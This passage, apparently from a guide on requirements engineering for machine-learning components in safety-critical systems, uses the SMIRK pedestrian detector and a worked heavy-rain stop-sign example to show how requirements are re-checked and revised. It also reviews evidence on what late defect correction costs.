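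Design decisions can also undermine a requirement that nobody has edited. SMIRK never reconsiders an object that the anomaly detector has rejected once. If the detector wrongly rejects a pedestrian in one image, the car will not brake for that pedestrian. PER-2 limits missed pedestrians per image, and its 7% limit is easier to accept if a later image can correct the error. The team therefore had a reason to check PER-2 again when it adopted this policy.

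Sometimes the investigation points to a cause outside the AI component. SMIRK detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25 of its system tests with pedestrians, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before the collision. They would have taken about a second to meet, long enough for working brakes to slow the car noticeably. The team would need to examine the brakes, the delay before they act, or the simulator, because a stricter limit on missed pedestrians would not help.

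Chen and colleagues list the steps for making a change to vehicles already on the road: assessing the change's impact, retesting, repeating verification and validation, controlling versions, updating the safety case and informing the people affected. A team can follow much the same steps during development.

### A component that fails in heavy rain

Suppose a vehicle travels at up to 20 m/s (72 km/h), takes ten images a second, and starts to brake once it detects a stop sign in ten of them. The component must make those ten detections between 80 and 40 metres from the line for at least 99.5% of signs, at every level of rain. The trace link records an assumed braking rate of 5 m/s².

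1. **Record the trigger.** In tests, the component fails for 0.3% of signs in conditions up to moderate rain and for 4% in heavy rain. If 2% of signs appear in heavy rain, the average is 0.37%, which is below the 0.5% limit. But the limit applies at every level of rain, so the component has failed.

2. **Report to the vehicle team.** ISO/PAS 8800 requires this. The report should define heavy rain in millimetres per hour, so that other engineers can design for it.

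3. **Follow the trace links upwards.** The braking rate of 5 m/s² may be realistic on a damp road, but suppose that the tyres manage only 3 m/s² in heavy rain. The car then needs 67 metres to stop. After ten detections it has only about 60 metres left, so it reaches the line at roughly 20 km/h. Even a perfect component would not prevent this, which means that the requirement itself is incorrect for heavy rain.

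4. **Follow the links downwards.** The data team checks how many of the heavy-rain images are real. If some are synthetic, as in Hawkins's dataset, a poor result might reflect the data as well as the model.

5. **Choose a remedy.** The vehicle team decides that the car must not drive itself in heavy rain, and adds a rain sensor to enforce this. If poor detection were the only problem, the sensor could overlook heavy rain one time in eight, because an eighth of 4% is 0.5%. But at 72 km/h the car would overrun every sign in heavy rain, so the sensor may overlook it only one time in 200.

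6. **Repeat the affected checks.** Showing that the sensor meets the stricter limit with 95% confidence would take about 600 separate spells of heavy rain without a failure. The team might prefer to reduce the top speed to 60 km/h. The car could then stop within 46 metres in heavy rain, which leaves two seconds, or 20 images, for detection. The sensor's limit would return to one in eight if the component still failed for only 4% of signs between 80 and 46 metres, and if sensor failures and missed signs were independent. A simulation should include cases where they coincide, since heavy spray might cause both.

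7. **Look for new gaps and conflicts.** Rain may become heavy while the car is crossing a junction, where stopping at once would be dangerous. The new requirement has to allow the car to clear the junction first.

8. **Issue the new version.** The record keeps the old requirement, the test result, the corrected braking rate and the name of the person who approved the change.

Training showed that the component performed badly in heavy rain, but the braking rate was wrong from the start. Somebody could have found that error before design by raising the objection about wet roads.

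SMIRK's results show why a team should also repeat the checks on requirements it did not mean to change. The anomaly detector cut the false-positive rate on the verification data from 0.21% to 0.015%, but it raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, which was still below the 7% limit. If the limit had been 3%, adding the detector to reduce false positives would have caused the system to fail its requirement on missed pedestrians.

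### What late discovery costs

Some defects remain hidden until people use the system. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer and is in clinical trials and clinical use. After it was deployed, the team discovered a hazardous condition they had not identified during design, so they re-evaluated their hazard analysis. The system had classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue. Such cases would have met a requirement that covered only correct classification.

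Requirements can be hard to define even with the right people involved. Paterson and colleagues report that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work closely together to define unsafe treatments for an AI system that recommends doses for sepsis. This was difficult because the illness and its treatment are uncertain, and training a model would not remove that uncertainty.

Engineers often justify early checks by claiming that a late correction costs 100 times as much as an early one. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) traces this figure to the software researchers Boehm and Basili. They wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is often about 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, but that the ratio is closer to five for small, non-critical systems.

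The evidence behind such figures is weak. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies and colleagues described it as "both very sparse and very old". They traced nearly every citation back to Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* or related works, and found only nine sources based on data from real projects. Workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, but without the raw data.

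Menzies and colleagues also analysed 171 software projects and in most cases found no significant increase in the time needed to resolve issues that were fixed later. All the projects followed the Team Software Process, whose discipline may have kept late corrections quick, so the result doesn't show that delay is harmless everywhere. It is still a good reason not to put a factor of 100 for late corrections in a project's budget.

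None of these figures measures the cost of correcting requirements for a learned component. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* suggests that delay costs most once an error is part of the architecture, the contracts or the deployed data, but presents this as a judgement rather than a measurement.

The work needed to reopen an AI component's requirements depends largely on how easily the team can replace its data. SMIRK's scripts generate 616 scenarios for each of eight pedestrian figures. If a reviewer noticed late that the set contained no girls, the team would have to model one, run another 616 scenarios, retrain the network and repeat the tests. Staging the same scenarios on a test track, at five minutes each, would take 51 hours, not counting the time to label the images.
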